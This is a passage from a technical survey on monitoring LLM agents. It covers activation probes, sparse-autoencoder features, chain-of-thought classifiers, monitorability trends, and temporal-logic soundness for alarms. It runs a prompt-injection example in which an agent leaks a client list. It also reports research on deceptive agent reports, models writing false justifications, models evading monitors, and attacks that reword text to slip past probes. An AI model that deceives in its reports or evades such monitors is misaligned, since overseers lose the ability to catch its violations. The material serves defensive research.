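The proof assumes that the model is frozen and deterministic. It still holds when tokens are sampled randomly, because each sampled token becomes part of *O* before it affects any later activation. The proof also assumes that *O* contains everything that went into *A*. If an operator's log omits the system prompt or some hidden reasoning, the activations can carry information about the missing text. Finally, the comparison is with an unrestricted decision rule, which, unlike an ordinary text classifier, could contain a copy of the model and compute *A*.

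This qualifies the earlier point that a monitor needs a new observation to tell apart runs that look identical. A probe supplies a new observation if the monitor receives only a log of events, but if the monitor already receives the full text, the probe supplies a computation on that text.

The computation can still be valuable. Whether this particular model is treating a sentence as an instruction depends on its weights, and a classifier without those weights can only estimate this from the text. The probe's score also takes very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Extracting the activations adds little delay. When Gao captured one layer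 of a 7-billion-parameter agent, single requests showed no measurable delay, and batches of eight took 0.067% longer.

Gao distinguishes the claims that different probe results can support. If a probe ranks held-out examples well, the information is accessible in the activations. The probe must beat a competent comparator that receives the same visible history at the same moment to show that it adds predictive value. Neither result implies privileged information or hidden intent, and using the score as an alarm requires further evidence about thresholds and error rates.

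### A deception probe on agent runs

*AgentDecept* shows that a signal can rank cases well and still be far from usable as an atomic proposition. It uses 477 variants of everyday tasks in email, shopping, payment and similar applications. Each variant puts pressure on the agent, such as an order from an authority, a threat to its future use or a corrupted file. A language-model judge voted three times on each run, checking the agent's reports against the execution record. It labelled misleading reports as falsification (a false claim), concealment (leaving out a known material fact) or equivocation (evasive wording). Zhang and colleagues state that these labels describe observable reporting, not the agent's subjective intent.

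To build the probes, they replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and for each type of deception trained a logistic regression on its layer-27 activations. Each run's score was its highest token score, which is ANY pooling with the threshold applied at the end. They then tested the probes on real runs by Gemini agents. The table's false-alarm rates are per neutral turn.

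| Target | Runs with / without it | AUC | Found at 1% false alarms | Found at 2% | Found at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 / 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three types | 39 / 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The falsification probe had an AUC of 0.979 but found only 7 of the 37 runs at the strictest setting. AUC averages over all possible thresholds, most of which would produce far more false alarms than an operator could accept. The broader target added only two positive runs, so the test gives almost no information about concealment or equivocation.

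The activations came from GLM but the agents ran on Gemini, so the scores are not evidence of what Gemini represented. In the terms of Gao's proof, the replay classifies the transcript. It may do this well, and it works for closed models, but the resulting atom should be called "the report is misleading" rather than "the model intends to deceive".

### Probes in production

Google and Anthropic have both published work on probes built for large-scale use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to flag prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, and Google used the findings in a deployed system. The probe they selected scores each token by passing activations from a middle layer through a small neural network. It then uses learned weights to average the scores in every ten-token window, and takes the highest average. They trained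 it only on short-context prompts and tested it on several kinds of unfamiliar input.

| Error | Linear probe, mean score | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a harmless short prompt | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags a harmless long prompt | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Flags a legitimate short security question | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Misses a short attack | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
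| Misses an attack in a long prompt | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Misses an attack spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Misses an attack rewritten as a narrative | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The long prompts contain up to about a million tokens, mostly harmless code. Averaging over that much text hides nearly every attack, as with the padded email in the invented example. Taking the maximum can instead cause false alarms, and one probe that did this flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The selected probe handles long prompts much better, but it still misses a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and over 40% of the rewritten ones. Kramár and colleagues got a lower overall error by sending the uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the error bars are wide.

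Anthropic's system screens conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe computes a running average of token scores while the model writes. If the average passes a threshold, a separate text classifier scores the exchange, and the system uses a weighted combination of the two scores to decide whether to flag it. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real traffic in shadow mode, meaning alongside the existing safeguards. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. In about 198,000 attempts, red-teamers (people hired to attack the system) found one high-risk vulnerability.

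Combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers, because the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's. This advantage does not require information that is missing from the text, since the probe and the small classifier have access to the same exchange and extract different things from it.

Both systems detect whether harmful content is present in a prompt or an exchange, and their labels could be assigned without establishing what the model intended. The production results are therefore good evidence for an atom such as "this text asks for help with a cyberattack", but much weaker evidence for *inj* in the sense the office rule requires.

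### How far to trust a feature's description

An SAE feature often comes with a description, so someone who needs the atom *inj* could search the dictionary for a feature described as "instructions embedded in documents". The description is useful only if it predicts when the feature will fire on new text.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of features whose descriptions do not match what they detect. One feature of Gemma-2-9B is described as firing on mentions of living rooms. It separated English sentences with and without that phrase at an AUC of 0.99, but on French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not fire on the French phrase. Another feature picked out texts about Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". If a feature for planted instructions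 had the same weakness as the living-room feature, an attacker could evade it by writing in French.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained models to describe a feature from its direction in activation space, without the usual example passages. A judge then compared the results with existing descriptions that had passed a quality filter. At layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, the best version agreed with the existing description for 52% to 56% of features sampled across the dictionary, and at layer 53 for about 25%. The existing descriptions are not ground truth, so a disagreement does not show which description is wrong, though some of the disagreements are surely the new method's errors.

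A high interpretability score does not prove that a feature matches a concept the model uses. When Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) fixed parts of the SAE at random values in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the interpretability score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. On synthetic data with known features, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

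Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether classifiers perform better on SAE features than on raw activations. They collected 113 binary classification datasets, on topics ranging from grammar to front-page headlines. For each dataset, they selected the SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these SAE probes with five standard methods on raw activations. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and measured its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

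When SAE probes were available, this procedure selected them for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also did not help when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. On eight datasets where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, they often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression. One apparent success depended on pooling. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes performed best from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% when they were compared with a raw-activation probe that learned how to weight the tokens.

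Later work has not overturned this result. The SAEs introduced in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat older ones on another benchmark but improve only marginally on these 113 datasets. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that more favourable studies need not contradict Kantamneni and colleagues, because the studies differ in pooling, choice of features, classifier and baseline. For a monitor, a raw-activation probe is usually the practical choice, and SAE features can help to find spurious patterns. For example, one feature that separated human from AI-written text fired mainly on punctuation, which exposed a difference in how the texts in that dataset ended. A raw-activation probe pointed to the same flaw, but the feature was easier to look up.

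### Formal limits on interpretation

The features of an SAE belong to its approximation of the model's activations, not to the model itself. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the features are only as trustworthy as this approximation, including on text an adversary has chosen. In one of their examples, the strongest features for a request concern culturing a pathogen. After a small rewording that keeps the meaning, they concern workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

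They measured this effect in five model families, using SAEs and transcoders (similar networks that imitate one of the model's internal computations). They compared each text's 20 strongest features before and after a paraphrase, and calculated overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both sets. At the worst layer, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap from 1 to between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and network. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.05 and 0.38. An overlap of 0.27 means that about 8 or 9 of the original 20 features remain among the strongest 20, and 0.05 means about 2 do.

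The formal part of the argument defines faithfulness over a set *H* of activations, meant to cover all the ways an adversary could reword a text. An SAE is δ-equivalent to the model on *H* if

‖*h* − SAE(*h*)‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ δ for every *h* in *H*,

so that no coordinate of any reconstruction is off by more than δ. An attack that finds a large error shows that δ must be at least that large. A verifier, which bounds the error over the whole set at once, proves that some δ is large enough. On GPT-2, both bounds increased in later layers. The increase in the attack's bound matters because it rules out the explanation that the verifier was merely too cautious.

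How much this proves depends on *H*. Ladner and Althoff would like to follow all synonym replacements through the model, but current verifiers can't do this with useful precision. Instead, at each layer they take the convex hull (the smallest convex set containing given points) of activations from sampled paraphrases. The hull includes activations that no sentence produces, which can make the test too strict. It can also miss activations from unsampled paraphrases, which the bound then does not cover.

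Interpreting the change in features as an error assumes that the model itself processes the paraphrases alike. But GPT-2 predicted a different next word for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. When the model's computation changes, a faithful set of features should change too. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this and require stable features only for a robust model.

One proposed remedy is to train the SAE with the verifier's error bound as part of the objective. For one layer of GPT-2, this cut the certified error by about 90% and left an average of 13.9 active features per token. Even so, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features could be proven to survive rewording. A faithful SAE may also lack a feature for the unsafe concept.

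A monitor does not need 20 stable features, though. It needs one atom to keep its truth value. A probe on raw activations also avoids the question of whether a replacement network is faithful, although a paraphrase can still push its score across the threshold. For a linear probe with weights *w* and bias *b*, stability is easy to check if *H* is a box with centre *c* and half-width *r*<sub>i</sub> in coordinate *i*. The lowest score anywhere in the box is

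*w* · *c* + *b* − Σ |*w*<sub>i</sub>| *r*<sub>i</sub>.

If this exceeds the threshold, the token fires for every activation in the box. The hard part is still finding a box that contains every relevant paraphrase but is small enough that the check can pass. A probe that learned a message's position in the conversation instead of its content could also pass easily, because rewording the message does not change its position.

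## What a classifier of written reasoning can and cannot report

A chain-of-thought classifier labels text, so anyone who doubts a label can read the passage and check it. A probe's labels are much harder to check. The classifier's main weakness is that the text may leave out something that influenced the agent.

### Cutting the text and tagging the pieces

Written reasoning can run to thousands of words, so the labelling function cuts it into passages and gives each one a tag from a fixed list. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) used this method, cutting the text at line breaks, to stop models from reasoning longer than necessary on mathematics and science questions. For passages *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>T</sub>, the tagger is a function φ that assigns each passage *s*<sub>i</sub> a tag τ<sub>i</sub> = φ(*s*<sub>i</sub>).

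To make the list, they had GPT-4o-mini describe the kinds of passage in 100 solutions to mathematics problems, then merged overlapping descriptions into 13 tags, such as "definition recall", "exploration" and "verification". GPT-4o-mini takes about a second to tag one passage, which is slow for a monitor, so they used its tags to train a version of BERT, a much smaller language model, to sort passages into three groups: building an answer, evaluating it, and everything else.

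The small tagger reached a macro-F1 of 0.82 to 0.83 on held-out passages and 0.76 to 0.88 on other models and datasets. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed and wrongly assigned tags, and weights every group equally. These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini's tags, which Belkhiter and colleagues did not compare with human ones. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the stronger GPT-4o was 0.601 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

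Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, did check their classifier against people. They tagged single sentences with eight "episodes" (read, analyse, plan, implement, explore, verify, monitor and answer), most of them from a theory of how people solve mathematics problems. Human annotators labelled 7,067 sentences, and GPT-5, given a guidebook, the preceding text and the earlier tags, chose the same tag for 86.33% of them (kappa 0.83). GPT-5 then tagged 410,991 sentences from 1,500 responses, an average of 274 per response. At the same error rate, about 37 sentences in an average response would have a wrong tag.

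Whether 37 wrong tags matter depends on what the monitor does with them. Belkhiter and colleagues stop the model by means of a ratio,

*R* = (passages building an answer) / (passages building or evaluating an answer),

counted from the start of the reasoning. When *R* has stayed at or below a threshold for five passages in a row, the model has to answer. On standard benchmarks this saved 20–50% of the tokens at similar accuracy. A single wrong tag hardly moves the ratio once the text is long. The office rule has no such cushion, because one wrong *inj* can arm the monitor or leave it unarmed.

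Neither list has a tag for following a planted instruction. Someone who wanted to base *inj* on written reasoning would have to define one and have people label agent runs to measure the tagger's accuracy. They would also need a pooling rule, such as making *inj* true at a step if any passage between that step's tool result and the next tool call has the tag "plans to follow an instruction found in the tool result". At step 3 of the office run, the agent writes this text after opening the second email and before fetching the client list, so a correct tag would come early enough to block the message at step 5.

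### When the text does not mention it

If no passage after step 3 has the tag, the model may not have taken up the planted request, which is what a false *inj* should mean. Or it may have taken up the request without stating this in its written reasoning. The tagger's output is the same in both cases. A confidence score for the tag doesn't help, because the tagger can correctly report with high confidence that a passage contains no plan even when the model has taken up the request.

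Sometimes the model writes the sentence but the operator never receives it. Belkhiter and colleagues point out that users of many closed models see only a summary of the model's reasoning.

A missing tag can be misleading, as data from Li and colleagues show. Exploration took up between 9% and 14% of the tokens from seven open reasoning models, whose full text they could tag, but less than 1% of the tokens from three closed reasoning models, for which they had only the final responses. The closed models presumably explored too, in text that outsiders could not tag. A monitor with the atom "the model considered alternatives" would wrongly record that they almost never did.

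In the next table, *inj* comes from a tagger, *approved* is false throughout, and the agent writes nothing after opening the second email. The table compares two ways of handling this gap. The first sets *inj* to false whenever the tag is missing. The second sets it to false only if there is positive evidence, such as a passage that traces the next action to the user's request, and otherwise sets it to a third value, unknown.

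| Step | Action | Reasoning after the tool result | *inj* if missing means false | Armed | *inj* if missing means unknown | Armed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the customer's question | The user wants a reply to this | false | no | false | no |
| 2 | Emails the answer | The user also wants the other mail sorted | false | no | false | no |
| 3 | Opens the second email | none | false | no | unknown | unknown |
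| 4 | Fetches the client list | none | false | no | unknown | unknown |
| 5 | Emails the list to an outside address | none | false | no | unknown | unknown |

A formula that contains an unknown value is itself unknown unless the other values determine the result. At step 3, the armed condition becomes "unknown or (false and true)", which is unknown. At step 5 the agent sends a message, so the monitor evaluates "true and unknown", which is also unknown.

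A rule of the form "always not *X*" can be satisfied only once the run has ended. If someone audits the run then, the first method returns "satisfied" because it marked *X* false at every step, even though the agent leaked the client list. The second method leaves the rule undecided, and the auditor can see that step 5 is the reason.

The difference is easier to overlook during the run, because both monitors display "undecided" at step 5. But the first monitor's stored values rule out a violation so far, and the second monitor's do not. An operator can program the second monitor to hold the message back and ask the user.

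The drawback is that the monitor can decide fewer cases. Suppose the tagger has an 80% chance of finding usable evidence after each tool result, independently each time, and the agent has received ten tool results since the last approval without adopting an instruction from any of them. The chance that all ten values of *inj* are known is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, about 11%. In the other 89% of cases, the armed condition is unknown and the user has to confirm a harmless message. If the operator avoids these confirmations by letting unknown cases through, the monitor blocks no more than it would if missing values counted as false.

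Logged atoms can remove some unknowns. If a tool result is only a fixed "message sent" notice, it contains no outside text for the agent to follow, so *inj* is false at that step whatever the agent writes. An approval also clears an earlier unknown.

### How often the reasoning reveals what matters

The weight of a missing tag as evidence depends on how often models write down what influences them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes written reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for safety. The 41 researchers came from major AI companies and research institutions. According to *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation* (Galetti, 2026), they valued written reasoning as a safeguard that a change of architecture could remove, and recommended that developers consider the effect on monitoring when they design models.

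Anthropic had tested this directly a few months earlier, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes. The researchers gave models test questions with hints about the answer. In the cases where a model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

With a mention rate of 25%, a missing tag is almost no evidence that *inj* is false. Suppose that *inj* is true at 1% of steps, that the model mentions it at 25% of those steps, and that the tagger makes no mistakes. Then *inj* is true at 0.75% of the steps without a tag, so a missing tag lowers the probability by only 0.25 percentage points.

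Both models are now old, and counting mentions is a strict test. Exame also reports on work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test were faithful by other measures. A tagger for *inj* might therefore do better if it also checked for effects of the planted text, such as a plan to fetch a client list that nobody requested.

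*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, is the usual reference for measuring this more broadly. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, list its three types of evaluation:

- Intervention evaluations change the input and test whether a monitor can tell that the change caused the outcome.
- Process evaluations test whether it can tell how the model arrived at the outcome.
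- Outcome-property evaluations test whether it can recognise a given property of the outcome.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines the main score as sensitivity (the share of real cases that the monitor flags) times specificity (the share of other cases that it leaves unflagged). A monitor that flags everything scores zero. One with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity scores 0.72, and so does one with the two figures swapped. Anyone using the monitor to supply an atom needs both figures, because missed cases and false alarms lead to different mistakes in the verdict.

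Intervention evaluations come closest to *inj*. According to *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), the target is an outcome that occurs with the intervention and would not have occurred without it, and no single run can show both. Evaluators therefore calculate the minimum share of the outcome's occurrences that the intervention must have caused. Suppose an agent forwards the client list in 60% of runs with a planted request and in 10% of runs without one. The planted request must then account for at least 50 of every 60 forwarding runs, a share of 0.83. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) takes the share of occurrences that the monitor attributes to the intervention, divides it by this minimum, and caps the result at 1. A monitor that attributes 30 of the 60 forwarding runs to the planted request would score 0.5 / 0.83, or 0.60.

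In this example, the monitor missed at least 20 runs that the planted text caused. The score does not show whether the reasoning left out the cause or the monitor missed it. The score also leaves out cases where the planted text influenced the reasoning without changing the outcome, some of which should count as *inj*.

Written reasoning can still help monitors a great deal. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether monitors could catch agents carrying out a secret side task. Access to the agents' reasoning raised the catch rate for GPT-5 by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two possible reasons are that METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning and that monitors already caught Claude very often from its actions alone.

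However, relying on written reasoning is getting riskier because newer models can do more without it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, links this to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Base models that predict text better also reason better without written steps, and some architectural changes improve this ability too. Wang and colleagues call the ability an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

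In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came to a similar conclusion from its pre-release tests of models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. AISI also found that recent models are better at avoiding monitors than earlier ones.

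Deciding to forward a client list because an email asks for it takes far less thought than a 40-minute mathematics problem, and a current model can probably do it without writing out any reasoning. Some runs contain no written reasoning for a classifier to tag. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in some of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the record consisted only of tool calls.

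### Which rules suffer

Unwritten reasoning does more harm when a decision depends on an atom being absent than when it depends on the atom being present. A single rule can contain both kinds of decision. The second rule in this table is a new example, for an agent that manages files.

| Rule | Decision based on a tag that is present | Decision based on a tag that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent must not send a message after taking up a planted instruction, unless the user approves | raising an alarm | passing the run as clean |
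| The agent must not delete a file unless it has considered whether a backup exists | allowing the deletion | raising an alarm |

An omission in the written reasoning leads the monitor to miss violations of the office rule. It cannot cause a false alarm under that rule, and an alarm based on a written plan to follow the email is still good evidence of a violation. Under the backup rule, an omission leads to false alarms, because the model may have considered the backup without writing that down. If current models omit more than older ones did, a monitor that treats missing tags as false will pass more bad runs under the office rule and stop more good runs under the backup rule.

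A tag that is present can also be wrong, particularly if it reflects well on the agent. Exame describes another experiment in which Anthropic's researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. An agent could likewise write that it has considered the backup even if its decision did not depend on one. A log provides a partial check, for example by showing whether the agent ever looked in the backup folder.

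Convincing text may also mislead the classifier. In an AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored runs in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed the violation in 19% of these runs when it received only the record of actions, and in 51% when it also received the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI published neither the number of runs nor an explanation. This monitor judged whole runs. A tagger that answers one narrow question per passage might be harder to mislead, but this would need testing.

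According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. A tag for "is working out how to combine several permissions to reach a restricted file" should therefore be more dependable than a tag for *inj*. Where the behaviour an atom describes takes little reasoning, the developer can sometimes rewrite the rule to require a written statement. For example, the rule could require the office agent to state which request each message answers before sending it, and the monitor could compare this with the user's logged requests. The agent might name the wrong request, but under this rule a missing statement would block the message.

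## When an alarm can still be trusted

A monitor whose atoms are sometimes wrong can still be reliable in one of two ways. Its alarms are sound if it raises them only when the agent really broke the rule, and its detection is complete if every violation raises an alarm. Either property is easy to get without the other. A monitor that never raises an alarm has sound alarms, and one that raises an alarm at every step has complete detection.

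In program analysis, "sound" often means the second property, so a sound bug finder misses no bug of the kind it looks for. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) follow this usage in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. They prove that no forbidden tool call gets through their system, Agent-C, and call this "soundness", which is complete detection in the terms used here.

### What the TRAC theorem covers

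Alamdari and colleagues' soundness theorem for TRAC assumes a perfect labelling function, one that assigns every relevant atom that holds and no atom that does not hold. Under this assumption, a TRAC verdict of "violated" or "satisfied" is always correct for the run.

Even with perfect labels, the theorem does not guarantee that every violation is detected, because a weak simplifier can leave a broken rule undecided. Alamdari and colleagues cite an earlier argument that such formulas rarely occur in real specifications. The office rule does not have this problem because its monitor evaluates a past-time condition directly at each step.

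Even when the labels are imperfect, the proof holds for the labelled trace, because progression receives only the atom values and rewrites the formula correctly for those values. "Violated" then means that no continuation of the labelled trace satisfies the rule. The verdict's implications for the agent depend on how the labelled trace differs from the true one. In the office run, the probe missed the planted request, and the client list went out even though the verdict was correct for the labels. Alamdari and colleagues had perfect labels when they computed the correct answers for their experiments, because a program could look up the atoms in the state of a simulated world, but no such state exists for an atom such as *inj*.

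### Errors in one direction

If an atom can be wrong in only one direction, half of the guarantee still holds. Which half depends on how the atom occurs in the alarm condition, the formula that triggers an alarm at any step where it is true. For the office rule, the alarm condition is "*send* and (not *approved* since *inj*)".

The first step is to write the alarm condition so that "not" stands only directly in front of atoms. These equivalences do most of the work:

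| Formula | Equivalent formula |
|---|---|
| not (*p* and *q*) | (not *p*) or (not *q*) |
| not (*p* or *q*) | (not *p*) and (not *q*) |
| not once *p* | historically not *p* |
| not (*p* since *q*) | (historically not *q*) or [(not *q*) since (not *p* and not *q*)] |

The last line covers the two ways "*p* since *q*" can fail. Either *q* has never held, or *p* has failed at some step after *q* last held.

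Once the formula has this shape, the following holds:

- Alarms are sound if atoms without "not" are never wrongly true and atoms with "not" are never wrongly false.
- Detection is complete if atoms without "not" are never wrongly false and atoms with "not" are never wrongly true.

The proof of the first statement is an induction on the parts of the formula. It shows that any part that holds at some step of the labelled trace also holds at that step of the true trace.

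1. Suppose the part is an atom *p*. If its label is true, *p* really holds, because the label is never wrongly true.
2. Suppose the part is "not *p*". If the label of *p* is false, *p* really is false, because the label is never wrongly false.
3. Suppose the part is "*p* and *q*" or "*p* or *q*". Whichever of *p* and *q* hold on the labelled trace also hold on the true trace, so the combination does too.
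4. Suppose the part is "*p* since *q*". On the labelled trace there is a step *j* at which *q* holds, and *p* holds at every step after *j* up to now. All of this carries over to the true trace, so the same step *j* makes "*p* since *q*" true there.

"Until" works like "since", but with a later step in place of an earlier one, and "once", "historically", "eventually" and "always" are special cases. The induction works because "since" and "until" are monotone in both arguments: making *p* or *q* true at more steps never turns a true formula false. The proof for complete detection uses the same argument, but starts from the true trace and reaches the labelled one.

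The result also holds for rules about the future, which are violated once every continuation of the trace would break them. If every continuation of the labelled trace breaks such a rule, so does every continuation of the true trace. To prove this, we add the same continuation to both traces and apply the induction to the negated rule.

Applied to the office rule, this gives:

| Atom | Occurs in the alarm condition | Error that can cause a false alarm | Error that can hide a violation |
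|---|---|---|---|
| *send* | without "not" | wrongly true | wrongly false |
| *approved* | with "not" | wrongly false | wrongly true |
| *inj* | without "not" | wrongly true | wrongly false |

If the log records *send* and *approved* correctly, the monitor's reliability depends only on *inj*. Alarms are sound if *inj* is never wrongly true, and detection is complete if it is never wrongly false. The table also shows why omissions in written reasoning hid violations of the office rule but caused false alarms under the backup rule. The backup rule's alarm condition, "*delete* and not once *considered*", negates the learned atom, so wrongly marking the atom false can trigger an alarm.

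Every real probe fires wrongly on some possible input, so for learned atoms the result is mainly useful for finding which labels to check. A reviewer who doubts the alarm at step 5 of the office run only needs to check whether *inj* was really true at step 3. TRAC helps by storing a witness, a list of the steps at which the formula changed, with the agent's inputs and outputs and the atom values at those steps. For a future-time version of the office rule, the witness would contain steps 3 and 5 but not step 4, so if the log had missed an approval at step 4, the reviewer could not find the mistake from the witness alone.

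### When an atom occurs both ways

The argument fails if the same atom occurs both with and without "not". The simplest case is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Suppose a rule says that a mail agent's report must match the log. With a learned atom *claimed* (the agent reported deleting the emails) and a logged atom *deleted*, the alarm condition is

(*claimed* and not *deleted*) or (*deleted* and not *claimed*).

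Suppose the classifier never invents a claim but sometimes misses one. Its errors go in only one direction, yet they cause both kinds of failure:

| What the agent did | Correct result | Result if the classifier misses the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the emails and reported it | no alarm | false alarm |
| Deleted nothing and reported a deletion | alarm | no alarm |

A monitor can avoid this by treating the two halves as separate rules. Alarms for "*claimed* and not *deleted*" are sound, because *claimed* is never wrongly true. The rule for "*deleted* and not *claimed*" catches every violation, but its alarms may be false. An operator could act on the first kind of alarm at once and send the second kind to a reviewer.

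A condition that compares time steps can have the same problem without any exclusive-or. For example, an alarm for each new injection might use the condition "*inj* and not previous *inj*". If *inj* fails to fire once in the middle of a series, the next firing looks new.

### A monitor with two thresholds

A more general solution is to set two thresholds on the probe's score. The developer sets the strict threshold high enough that *inj* is really true whenever the score exceeds it, and the lenient threshold low enough that *inj* is really false whenever the score is below it. When the score falls between them, the value of *inj* is unknown.

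The monitor then evaluates two versions of the alarm condition. In the first, *inj* uses the strict threshold where it occurs without "not" and the lenient one where it occurs with "not". By the polarity argument, alarms from this version are sound. The second version swaps the thresholds, so its detection is complete. Whenever the first version raises an alarm, the second does too. The result is a certain violation if both raise an alarm, a possible violation if only the second does, and no violation if neither does.

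The next table applies this to the office run, with a strict threshold of 0.7 and a lenient one of 0.3. Each step's score is the highest token score in the tool result. Steps 1 and 3 use the token scores from the earlier pooling example, and the scores for the other steps are invented. As before, *approved* is false throughout.

| Step | Highest score | *send* | Armed, strict | Armed, lenient | Result |
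|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | false | no | yes | no violation |
| 2 | 0.2 | true | no | yes | possible violation |
| 3 | 0.8 | false | yes | yes | no violation |
| 4 | 0.2 | false | yes | yes | no violation |
| 5 | 0.1 | true | yes | yes | certain violation |

At step 2, the monitor can hold the reply to the customer and prompt the user for approval. If the user approves, this disarms the lenient version and releases the message. At step 5, the monitor can block the message. With a single threshold of 0.5, the monitor would have given the same alarm at both steps.

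The drawback is the extra question at step 2, and a wider gap between the thresholds leads to more such questions. The guarantee also depends entirely on both thresholds being right. If an attacker words a request so unusually that its highest score is 0.05, the monitor returns "no violation", just as it would for an ordinary email.

### When every possible trace agrees

A score between the two thresholds makes *inj* unknown, as a missing tag did for the chain-of-thought classifier. A general principle from runtime verification covers both cases. In Bollig's formulation, a monitor may return a definite verdict only if the rule has the same truth value in every run compatible with the observations.

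An observer who knows which runs of a system are possible can sometimes infer the value of a hidden atom. In one of Bollig's examples, the observer sees *p* at every normal step and nothing at the step where a hidden error occurs, so the missing *p* reveals the error immediately. In another, a visible signal always follows the error, but the delay has no upper limit. The observer will still detect every error, though perhaps too late to act on it. These inferences require a model of the system's possible runs, which nobody has for a language model. A developer can supply only weaker assumptions, such as the earlier one that a fixed notice cannot make *inj* true.

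*Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) presents monitors that apply the principle automatically. Each unknown input becomes a variable in a formula, and a solver checks whether each verdict is possible for some values of the variables. In the paper, a monitor is sound if everything it infers follows from the rule, the observations and the assumptions, and perfect if it also infers everything that follows from them.

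One of their examples limits the sum of the last three readings of a processor's load to 15. The first reading is missing, but the monitor can assume it was between 1 and 5. The next three are 4, 5 and 7, which add up to 16, so the fourth reading breaks the rule. A monitor that tracks only the range of the running total cannot detect this. After three readings its total is between 10 and 14. It then adds 7, subtracts a number between 1 and 5, and gets a range of 12 to 20. The symbolic monitor keeps the missing reading as a variable *x*, which cancels out when it computes (*x* + 9) + 7 − *x* = 16.

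Something similar can happen with Boolean atoms. In another example, *a* and *b* start with opposite values, and at each step the same unknown input either flips both or leaves both alone. The rule requires exactly one of them to be true. A monitor that evaluates "unknown exclusive-or unknown" gets "unknown" at every step. But *a* and *b* stay opposite for any input, so the symbolic monitor can verify the rule without reading the input.

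This matters when a rule uses a learned atom both with and without negation. Suppose an agent must quarantine any email that contains a planted instruction and answer any email that does not. It does neither for one email, and the probe's score for *planted* lies between the two thresholds. The alarm condition is "(*planted* and not *quarantined*) or (not *planted* and not *answered*)". The agent has broken the rule whichever value *planted* has, so a perfect monitor reports a certain violation. The two-threshold monitor reports only a possible violation, because neither half of the condition is certain by itself.

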